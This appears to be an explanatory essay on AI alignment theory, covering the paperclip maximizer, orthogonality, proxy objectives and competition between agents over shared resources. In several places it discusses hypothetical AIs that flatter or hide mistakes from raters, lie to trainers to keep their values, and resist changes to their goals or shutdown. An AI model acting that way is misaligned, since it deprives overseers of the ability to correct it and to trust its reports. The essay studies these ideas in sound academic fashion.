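The example dates from 2003. Yudkowsky mentioned it that March on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about future technology, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in a paper he presented at a conference that summer. Bostrom presumably wrote the paper some months earlier, so it isn't clear from the dates who thought of it first.

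Bostrom (2003) argues in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it might have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist every attempt to change it. Later in the paper, he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a goal system and end up with a paperclip-making superintelligence, which converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

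Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. According to a historical note in LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the example features paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind an AI whose designers give it one goal, but whose internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them, such as making tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. Clearer instructions would not prevent that failure. In the popular version, which sounds like a rather silly forecast with the moral that people should give clearer instructions,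 a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips and forgets to tell it when to stop. Bostrom's second use of the example is closer to this version because he blames a design mistake, but it does not include a factory owner or a careless order.

People easily read their own purposes into the machine, as a 2004 exchange on another mailing list shows. Keith Henson suggested that a paperclip maximiser might start to think about what paperclips are used for. It might then switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, summarised his own view as "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". The terminal goal of Henson's machine is to keep documents together, and paperclips are its means. For a machine whose terminal goal is paperclips, the fact that people use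 them to hold paper is useful only for predicting what people will do.

### Goals with a limit

Suppose instead that a machine's utility rises with the number of paperclips until there are a million, then stays flat. This is a *satiable* utility function, one that stops rising once the agent has enough of what it values. Every future with at least a million paperclips has the same maximum utility, whether the paperclips are in a thriving city or on a dead planet. The cap removes the machine's reason to convert the Earth into paperclips, and most of its demand for steel, but doesn't give it any reason to care about the city.

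The machine may not stop at a million, either. If it is 99.9% sure that it has counted correctly, recounting or making a few thousand spares would slightly raise its expected utility. The function includes no penalty for the extra work, so the machine has a reason to continue.

Proving a theorem is also a goal with limited utility, because one proof is enough, but the effort a machine puts into it may not be limited. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. A machine might have a utility of 1 if it proves the conjecture and 0 otherwise. LessWrong suggests that the machine might convert all available matter into computers, even though its goal is purely mathematical. Whether it would depends on how hard the proof is. If a laptop can find a proof in an afternoon, the machine can finish without more computers. If the hypothesis is false, no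 valid proof exists, and a machine that couldn't rule one out would have a reason to keep adding computers.

### Goals that stand in for something better

Profit seems closer to what people want, because a company usually earns it by selling things that people choose to buy. But a profit function counts only money received and spent, so it leaves out the value of a clean river that nobody pays for and the regret a customer feels later. A machine with enough power could raise profits by eliminating its competitors or by leaving its customers no choice but to buy. If its utility depended on the figure in the accounts, it might be able to raise that figure without any customers. Its designers could define profit more carefully to exclude fraud and coercion, but they would then be adding terms for things other than profit.

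An AI that maximizes human approval has a reason to avoid disasters, since people would presumably disapprove of them. But it can earn approval by flattering the people who rate it or hiding its mistakes from them, as well as by doing good work. If the ratings are the same, so is its utility. With enough power, it could also change the raters. In one of LessWrong's examples, an AI tries to increase the number of smiles, as a measure of human happiness, by reshaping people's faces or filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

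Flourishing is meant to cover everything that makes human lives go well, so a complete function for it would have no such gaps. Nobody has written one, but even a crude attempt ranks futures very differently from a count of paperclips. Consider three futures:

- *Converted.* A machine has turned the Earth's iron into paperclips, and no people remain.
- *Managed.* Machines keep people healthy and in good company, and make every decision for them.
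- *Free.* People run their own lives, with more illness and loneliness, and own fewer paperclips.

The crude function for human flourishing scores health, friendship and freedom from 0 to 10 each and adds the scores. The paperclip function counts paperclips, assuming they all last equally long. The capped version reaches its maximum of 1 at a million paperclips.

| Future | Paperclip function | Capped function | Health | Friendship | Freedom | Flourishing function |
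|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | 10²⁷ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Managed | 2,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Free | 500,000 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

The paperclip function ranks the converted future first, the capped function ranks it joint first, and the flourishing function ranks it last. A gamble shows the difference between the two paperclip functions more clearly. Each machine could be offered either the managed future for certain or a one-in-a-trillion chance of the converted future, with no paperclips if the gamble fails. The uncapped machine would gamble, because the gamble yields 10¹⁵ paperclips on average, half a billion times as many as the managed future contains. The capped machine would refuse to give up a certain utility of 1 for an expected utility of one trillionth.

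The flourishing function also gives an embarrassing result, ranking the managed future slightly above the free one even though nobody in the managed future decides anything. Bostrom warned of this in 2003 as a subtler failure than paperclips. A superintelligence might create a world that people now would judge desirable, but that turns out to be a "false utopia" in which something essential has been permanently lost.

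### Why flourishing is hard to write as a function

One possible repair is to multiply the three scores instead of adding them. The free future then scores 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, and the managed one scores 0 because it has no freedom. But a world of healthy, free, friendless hermits would also score 0, the same as a world without people. Weights or minimum levels might fix that case but would probably give a bad result in another. The list of components is also disputable because it omits knowledge, beauty, animal welfare and much else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, contrasts human values with goals such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi, and says that an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to create.

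A theory of what makes life good should settle which components a good life has and how to combine them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that no existing theory is good enough to hand to a very powerful machine. They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories did exactly as it was told. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years for a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. It can do this by methods nobody expects, and it follows the principles literally, without common sense. If it receives no answer in time, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

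Suppose a machine's utility function is to maximise pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a view among neuroscientists that pleasure is a kind of gloss that certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add to a sensation. Under this definition, the machine could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains to enjoy lying still on the ground. If the definition counted any reward signal in any mind, the machine would do best by filling the universe with the smallest minds that can have a reward signal. A machine designed to minimise suffering could kill everyone painlessly.

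Satisfying people's desires sounds more respectful, but one person's desires can conflict with another's, and a single person's desires can be inconsistent, as the answers to Allais's lotteries suggest. It may be easier for an AI to change people's desires than to satisfy them, since the conflicts would disappear if everyone wanted only to lie on the ground. Rules can also conflict, and even a single rule against harming people gives no guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone.

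Philosophers call these cases intuition pumps, and they persuade only to the extent that the reader recoils from them. A convinced hedonist could reply that a universe of tiny blissful minds merely looks strange to us. I find that hard to accept, but the argument holds even if the hedonist is right. Enough thoughtful people reject each of these futures that a designer could not choose one of the theories and expect general agreement. Muehlhauser and Helm compare moral philosophy to a merry-go-round, because each new theory meets a new counterexample.

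The genie's literalness is a weaker part of the argument. Language models usually work out what a loosely worded request means, and Bostrom noted in 2003 that a superintelligence would not always need a full definition of its goal. People could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend something similar, an ideal preference theory, which defines the good as roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. This replaces a long list of goods with a short description of a procedure. Someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how much reflection is enough, and what to do if people still disagree afterward. The machine would also have to adopt the result as its goal, not just work it out.

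*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the difficulty as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). The paper allows for several principals and traces the problem to two causes: the agent's objective may differ from what the principals really want, or the two sides may have different information. Even a machine with a utility function that perfectly captured human flourishing could therefore go wrong, for example by prescribing a drug without knowing that the patient was allergic to it.

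*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function to a contract, which can rarely cover every situation. When a builder's contract doesn't mention the neighbour's fence, law and custom still discourage the builder from driving a truck through it. A machine guided only by its reward function has nothing comparable to fill such gaps.

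### What happens to the things a function leaves out

The harm an incomplete utility function does depends on what happens to the things it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility, U(s), rises with every one of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents limited resources such as land, money or attention. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully used, one attribute can increase only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum.

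The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot receives a proxy, a fixed utility function that includes only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes. The robot then maximizes the proxy within the constraint.

According to the first theorem, if this process reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The robot would do this even without hostility towards the omitted attribute, because the attribute uses resources that the robot can use elsewhere.

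Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because these are easier to measure than well-being.

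Suppose that the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 in that order, and that none can fall below zero. The squares add up to exactly 100, and the utility is 16. If the system raises revenue and quality together at the expense of the other two, the site at first improves:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
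| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Halfway through, the proxy has risen fivefold and the site has improved. Continuing to optimize the same proxy then makes the site worse than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same eventual loss whichever two attributes they choose for the proxy.

The loss here is modest because a score of zero for diversity or well-being isn't a catastrophe. The first theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives the conditions for a guaranteed disaster. Roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, the person's utility will end up below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum for that level.

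A smaller example shows why the conditions matter. Two goods share a budget, so adding a unit of one means removing a unit of the other. Each good has a penalty for scarcity that starts at 1, halves with every unit gained, and doubles with every unit lost. The total penalty is therefore 2 at the start. If the proxy includes only the first good and the robot moves five units to it, the penalties become 1/32 and 32. After ten units the total is about 1,024, and it keeps doubling until the second good reaches its minimum. If every unit of either good were always worth the same, the robot could remove all of the second good and leave the person no worse off. The harm comes from diminishing returns, as it did for King Midas, who had more gold than he could use and nothing to eat.

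One reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, summarises the theorem as saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space of outcomes is arbitrarily bad. This is a fair warning about how much the result depends on its assumptions, but it leaves out the part about shared resources, which explains why the robot would go to the bad part at all. The generally favourable meta-review mentions a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world systems.

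Several of the assumptions fail in ordinary cases. The theorems require the proxy to always rise with the attributes it includes, so they don't cover the capped paperclip function. They also require the robot to optimise without end, but most real systems stop at some point. Finally, they require that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. This isn't true in a factory whose workers make more paperclips when they are healthy, because a manager who cared only about paperclips would still pay for a doctor. The workers would lose this protection once the manager could replace them with machines.

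Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss within their model. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain for the person. This is hard in practice, because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This can fail if the robot is wasteful and destroys a great deal of well-being for a trace of extra revenue. Such a robot could do harm within moments, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If the robot sacrifices the attributes the proxy leaves out only as far as the proxy requires, the person can instead keep updating the proxy to target whichever attributes would benefit most from extra resources. At the website's starting point, a small amount of resources does seven times as much good in revenue or quality as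 in diversity or well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy to begin with, but they should have changed it once all four scores reached 5. To do that in time, they need a robot that changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't hinder them from changing its goal. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would fail the second requirement, since it would resist any change to its goal.

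## Why different agents would have different utility functions

The paperclip machine and the staple machine have different goals because we imagined them that way. Real AI agents might all rank the states of the world alike, and then none of them would care which one got the steel. The argument that AI agents will compete therefore depends on having a reason to expect their utility functions to differ, and the usual starting point is the orthogonality thesis.

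### The orthogonality thesis

In the 2012 paper where he named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, not wisdom about what to want.

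*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes an idealised design in which the planner and the utility function are separate parts, and any planner works with any utility function as long as their inputs and outputs fit together. Improving the planner makes the agent more capable whatever its goal, and changing the paperclip machine's goal to staples would not affect its ability to plan.

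The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to represent a complicated goal, and a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom notes that his thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who examines Bostrom's argument, summarizes its supposition as the claim that there are no in-principle restrictions on what arbitrarily intelligent agents might want. Predicting competition requires a stronger claim, that the agents people actually build will tend to have different goals. This doesn't follow from the first claim, just as a printing press that can print any text may still print identical copies all day.

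### Would intelligent agents agree about morality?

Some philosophers expect intelligent agents to converge on the same values, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and come to want it. Their argument usually starts from moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will end up with the same values. Mathematicians who have never met agree about which numbers are prime, and two well-informed machines might similarly agree about whether cruelty is wrong. Such an AI would adopt the true values even if its designers didn't want it to, so a company that asked its AI to pursue profit might find that it refuses on moral grounds.

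Bostrom's reply depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as something like skill at planning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he wants. Likewise, an AI could be a superb planner but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts, even if those facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them.

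David Hume held that beliefs never motivate action without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and go on making paperclips. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate action by themselves, the machine's desire for paperclips might override them, or the machine might become highly intelligent without acquiring them.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would refuse to detonate because there are people below. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse, so anyone who thinks the smarter bomb would has to explain which difference between the two would make it do so.

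The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Against Coercion* predicts convergence only for an AI that is a genuine moral agent, and Bostrom claims only that a powerful planner need not be one. In his reply, he defends the possibility of a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser, but he leaves open whether the training that produces good planners also tends to give them some moral sense.

Agents who agree completely about morality might still have different utility functions. If morality requires parents to put their own children first, two parents who both follow this rule will each want their own child to get the last place at a school.

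### Where the differences would come from

People want different things from AI agents. Bostrom suggests that if an agent's builders are competent, we can predict something about its behaviour from who they are and what they want it to do. By the same reasoning, competent builders who want different things will produce agents with different goals. A single developer with many customers could also produce agents with different goals. If Heylighen is right that language models take their goals from whoever writes the prompt, two copies of one model negotiating for a buyer and a seller have opposed goals. Those goals may last only as long as the negotiation, but the copies work against each other until it ends.

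Training can also produce a goal that nobody asked for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods fail to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. In one example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream, which she may do because she enjoys them more or because she is looking after her health. An assistant that had learned to value vegetables for their own sake might keep serving them after Alice's doctor told her to stop. The paper also describes a simple environment where this kind of confusion leads to highly undesirable outcomes.

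*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists other ways systems that learn from reward can go wrong, including badly specified rewards and distributional shift, in which a system encounters conditions unlike those it was trained in.

Such mistakes make a machine's goals differ from its designers' goals, but machines that make the same mistake can still share a goal. Two assistants that learn from the same records of Alice by the same method may well both end up valuing vegetables. Their goals will differ only if something in their training differs, such as the examples they learned from or the random numbers their networks started with.

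Later training can widen a small difference between agents' values. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that learning values is unlike learning facts because the agent already has some values, which affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. Suppose a machine already likes paperclips and knows that an honest answer will lead its trainers to teach it to like staples instead. It has a reason to lie, while a machine without that attachment would answer honestly and learn to like staples. The same training could therefore leave their values further apart than before. Armstrong's argument is theoretical, and he finds a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to several possible utility functions, though he warns that this design may be too restrictive.

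Goals can also change when an agent upgrades itself or builds a successor. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) explains that a more efficient algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, but if the same upgrade subtly alters its goals, the system may behave badly by its present standards for just as long. The risk is greatest when the original goals are implicit in complicated code, so he expects such systems to try to make their goals explicit. Bostrom similarly worries that copying a human brain digitally, or enhancing the copy later, could corrupt its values.

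Small errors add up over generations. If each new version has a 95% chance of inheriting its predecessor's goal intact, the goal has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. If two separate lines of successors start from the same machine, the chance that both still have the original goal after ten generations is about 36%.

### Identical copies with opposed goals

Even a perfect copy of an agent may want different outcomes from the original. *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (Skalse, 2018) counts an agent as optimising a utility function if it pushes its environment towards states that score higher on that function. If two copies of an agent with the goal "gain resources" share an environment, each tries to gain resources for itself. They push the environment towards different states, so by this definition they optimise different utility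 functions, although their code is the same.

The two copies have different utility functions because their goal is an *indexical goal*, one that refers to the agent itself. As Robert Miles pointed out in a comment on Skalse's post, an instruction to maximise "the resources that I have control over" doesn't assign a number to any state of the world until we specify which agent is running it. If R₁ and R₂ are the amounts of steel that the two copies hold, measured by the number of boxes it can make, the same line of code becomes u₁ = R₁ in copy 1 and u₂ = R₂ in copy 2. When they divide enough steel for 100 boxes, R₂ = 100 − R₁, so whatever raises one copy's utility lowers the other's by the same amount.

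The goal "more paperclips exist" doesn't mention the agent. If both copies are equally good at turning steel into paperclips, the two goals compare as follows:

| Who gets the steel | Copy 1 wants "steel for me" | Copy 2 wants "steel for me" | Either copy wants "more paperclips to exist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 gets all of it | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each gets half | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Copy 2 gets all of it | 0 | 100 | 100 |

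The copies that want steel for themselves rank the three outcomes in opposite orders, while the copies that want paperclips to exist don't mind who makes them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the stronger one can control the universe. The weaker AI would have no reason to do this if it wanted the universe for itself.

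Readers of Skalse's post disagreed about how common such differences are. Linda Linsefors noted that two reward learners will each pursue their own reward signal, and that the two signals are physically separate. This applies to agents whose goal is reward itself, like the one Hibbard defined, but not to every system that has learned from rewards. Chris van Merwijk argued that an agent doesn't even need a concept of itself, because two identical worms in different places already affect the world differently. philh replied that such agents have the same utility function and merely take different actions. One way to settle this is to compare how the two worms would rank the same complete outcomes. If each worm acts only to fill its own gut, their rankings would differ, and so would their utility functions.

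A reader, cousin_it, objected that very smart copies would avoid the problem. Before either copy has observed anything, it doesn't know which copy it is. Each could therefore replace its goal with a sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, each weighted by the probability of being that copy. For two equally likely copies, the new function is 0.5 × R₁ + 0.5 × R₂, which equals 50 however they divide the steel, so they have no reason to compete over it.

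Skalse accepted that some agents might do this, but pointed out that any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting. The objection would therefore prove too much, since it would also imply that very intelligent agents rarely have different utility functions. Van Merwijk added that, in practice, an agent may not know it has copies, or may be unable to change its code until it has looked around and found the tools. In reply, cousin_it said the objection was mostly about idealised agents.

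### Why the differences would last

Once two agents have different goals, each has a reason to keep its own. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind his talk, Omohundro argues that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His example in the talk is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, the agent would work against its original goal. An agent that foresaw this would refuse the change.

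The agent refuses because it judges the change by its present goal. Suppose the paperclip machine makes 10 boxes a day for ten days. At the end of the first day, someone offers to change its goal to staples, which it would make at the same rate. It will make 100 boxes of paperclips in total if it refuses, but only 10 if it accepts. Its present utility function counts only paperclips, so it refuses. Its later self would value the 90 boxes of staples, but the present function gives no weight to staples or to the later self's satisfaction.

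Bostrom calls the resulting instrumental goal *goal-content integrity*. It covers only terminal goals, so the machine would readily drop a plan to buy wire if it found cheaper rod. He suggests that for software, keeping the terminal goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can duplicate itself may lose little when one copy shuts down, as long as another copy with the same goal keeps running.

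Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their utility functions. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of memory and would probably never apply. It might also change its goals because it already wanted to become more compassionate, or to influence other agents. People let their values change more freely. For example, someone who doesn't currently like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it.

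Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for goal preservation relies on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. By the second day, when she doesn't paint, she no longer has the goal, so she has never failed to pursue a goal while she had it.

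Southan posted the paper on LessWrong as *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, and a critic there replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. The paper anticipates this objection and argues that an agent would normally be irrational to make sure it will lack the means it needs later, but not when the means is keeping the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it goes unmet.

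That exception is hard to defend. If Marian poured away her only tin of paint on the first evening, she would clearly be acting against her goal. Leaving the button alone has the same result, which is just as foreseeable and just as unwelcome to her.

Other readers expressed the disagreement in symbols. Let V₀ be the machine's utility function now, Vₜ its utility function on day t, and sₜ the state of the world that day. An agent that judges the future by its present goal maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ) over the coming days. If offered the change to staples, it expects a total of 100 from refusing and 10 from accepting, so it refuses. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have that day maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ). It expects a total of 100 either way, because it counts staples on the days when it wants them, so it has no reason to refuse. But it would score even higher by adopting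 a goal that is trivially easy to meet, such as leaving the steel where it is. An agent that looks only one step ahead also has no reason to protect its goal.

Southan replied that the paper argues only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. It doesn't predict what agents will do, and Southan agreed that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational. Even if the paper is right, agents that judge the future by their present goals will keep those goals, so whether future agents do so depends on whether people build agents of that sort. One reader expects people to build them, because humans are roughly like that, current models seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful agents that aren't. Southan found this plausible but noted that it might not apply to a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

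An agent may want to keep its goal and still be unable to, because developers can retrain it against its preferences for as long as they control it. Goal preservation can maintain agreement between agents as well as disagreement. Two machines that both valued human flourishing would refuse to have their goal changed to making staples.

### What pushes agents towards the same goals

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models ranked outcomes more similarly, possibly because the models learn from much of the same text. Heylighen argues that a model that learns to imitate human arguments also learns the values implicit in them, because it selects answers that are likely to satisfy its users and doesn't separate knowledge from values. He concludes that orthogonality doesn't apply to language models. A model asked to plan paperclip production would gather the relevant knowledge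 and design an efficient system. Even if some technique could turn living tissue into paperclips, nothing in the model's training would suggest using it, except perhaps the commentary on Bostrom's thought experiment.

Bostrom's thesis concerns all possible agents, not just those that learn from human text, so this argument does not refute it. The argument does weaken the prediction that the agents people build will have very different goals. It is a weaker objection when developers also reward models for succeeding at tasks, because those rewards can favour a plan that no human writer would have suggested.

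Similar training methods may also lead to similar goals, including bad ones. If several companies make the same mistake of training for a means instead of the intended end, their agents may all have the same unintended goal. Those agents might have little reason to compete with one another but strong reason to compete with people.

It is less clear how much agents with human values would agree. Bostrom argues that the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a friendly superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would agree on if we knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects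 that this proposal treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses our best selves would reject. The paper denies that human ethics has a shared core. If it is right, AI systems that faithfully learned the values of different communities would disagree where those communities do.

Deliberate alignment could make agents agree or conflict, depending on whom they serve. If every developer gave its agents the same impartial concern for human flourishing, the agents would want the same outcomes and would disagree only when their beliefs differed. But if each agent serves its own user, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent will want different prices, however well aligned they are. "Help my user" is an indexical goal, meaning that whom it refers to depends on which agent holds it, so two agents can learn it from the same data and still want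 different outcomes. A comparison of models' preferences can easily miss this kind of conflict. For example, two models that both rank receiving a pet parrot highly will count as similar, even though they would compete if there were only one parrot.

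## The argument from different utility functions to competition

Two models that want the same parrot compete for it, but if one wanted the parrot and the other wanted a bicycle, both could have what they want. Having different utility functions is therefore not the same as competing. The argument that AI agents will compete combines the premise that their utility functions differ with three premises about resources:

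1. The agents' utility functions differ.
2. Each agent can raise its utility by using more resources.
3. The agents draw on the same resources.
4. Those resources are limited, and what one agent uses, the other can't use.
5. Therefore, one agent can gain only if the other loses.

Premise 2 depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom's claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals. Some philosophers dispute this claim.

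Premise 1 has to be about how the agents rank divisions of the resource. Two machines that disagree only about what colour to paint the factory will rank every division of the steel alike, so they don't satisfy it. But two copies with identical code satisfy it if each wants "steel for me".

Premise 4 is true of steel, electricity and an hour on a particular computer, but not of a drawing of a better tool for bending wire, because both machines can use the drawing at once. Even with steel, the conclusion holds only when all of it is in use. If 20 units are sitting unused, either machine can take them without depriving the other of anything it was using.

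Such agents prefer different futures, so their plans eventually diverge even though their utility functions haven't changed. For a while the paperclip machine and the staple machine may follow the same plan, since both want the ore mined, the mill running and the steel delivered on time. Their plans diverge when the steel arrives, because one wants to make it into paperclips and the other into staples.

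### The steel example

Suppose that one unit of steel makes one box of either product, and that there are 100 units. One agent turns x units into paperclips, and the other turns the remaining 100 − x into staples. If each agent values all its boxes equally, their utilities are

u_P = x and u_S = 100 − x

If they start with 50 units each and one unit moves to the paperclip agent, its utility rises to 51 and the staple agent's falls to 49. The same trade-off applies however the units are divided.

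The staple agent's utility is just the number of boxes of staples, s. Paperclips appear in the formula for u_S only because the agents share a fixed supply, so that s + x = 100. The formula doesn't mean that the staple agent dislikes paperclips. Neither agent's utility function itself includes the other agent or its product.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe this kind of indifference more generally in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the world into regions and add up an agent's utility region by region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same utility whatever happens there. It may still have a reason to act there, because it can gather resources to use in regions it does care about. For the paperclip agent, the staple factory is such a region.

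The one-for-one exchange depends on the scales chosen for the two utilities, but the two agents rank all the possible divisions in opposite orders whatever the scales.

### Changing one premise at a time

Suppose the paperclip agent needs only 30 units of steel to fill an order, and the staple agent needs only 40. Once each agent has what it needs, Premise 2 is false. Together they use 70 units and leave 30, and neither is worse off because of the other. Their utility functions still differ, but the difference no longer makes them compete. If the next delivery is only 60 units, they will be 10 units short and will compete again.

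Premise 3 is false if the staple agent makes its staples from copper, because it then has no use for the steel. But the two agents may still need the same electricity, floor space or truck. Their different needs would prevent all competition only if they had no scarce input in common.

The agents may also be able to get more out of the supply by working together. Suppose that each makes 50 boxes from 50 units when working alone. If one drew all the wire and the other did all the cutting, they would waste less and could make 150 boxes' worth of goods from the same steel. Any split from 51 and 99 to 99 and 51 would leave both better off than working alone. They therefore have a common interest in working together, but they still compete over how to divide the 50 extra boxes.

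Finally, the agents' goals may overlap. Suppose the staple agent values each box of paperclips half as much as a box of staples. Its utility is then

u_S = (100 − x) + ½x = 100 − ½x

Each unit of steel that goes to the paperclip agent now lowers the staple agent's utility by half as much as before. If the staple agent valued the two products equally, its utility would be 100 however the steel was divided. If it valued paperclips more than staples, it would give its own steel to the paperclip agent, and the competition would end.

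Halving the loss doesn't change an agent's behavior as long as the agents are only dividing steel. The new utility function is half the old one plus 50, and rescaling a utility function like this never changes a choice. An agent that half cares about paperclips still wants all 100 units, just like one that doesn't care about them at all. The two can behave differently when taking steel uses up resources. Suppose that fetching a unit from the other agent's yard uses fuel worth 0.6 boxes of staples. The agent that doesn't care about paperclips gains 0.4 by fetching it, while the one that half cares would lose 0.1, so it leaves the steel where it is.

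Partial concern also has more effect if each additional box is worth less than the one before. If the staple agent's utility is √s + ½√p, where p is the number of boxes of paperclips, it does best by leaving 20 units of steel for paperclips. Its utility is then about 11.2, compared with 10 if it takes everything. It still has a reason to compete for the other 80 units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly warn that a region may not be safe even from an agent that places some value on what happens there.

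### Agents that can have enough

The two agents with orders for 30 and 40 boxes had satiable utility functions, and we assumed that they were sure of success. A satiable agent that isn't sure may want more than it needs, as the machine with a target of a million paperclips did. Suppose the paperclip agent gets a utility of 1 for filling its order and 0 otherwise. With exactly 30 units of steel it has a 99% chance of success, because some boxes may turn out faulty. Every ten spare units cut its risk of failure to a tenth:

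| Steel held | Chance of filling the order | Utility gained from the last ten units | Gain if ten units cost 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | – | – |
| 40 | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 99.99% | 0.0009 | −0.0011 |
| 60 | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00191 |

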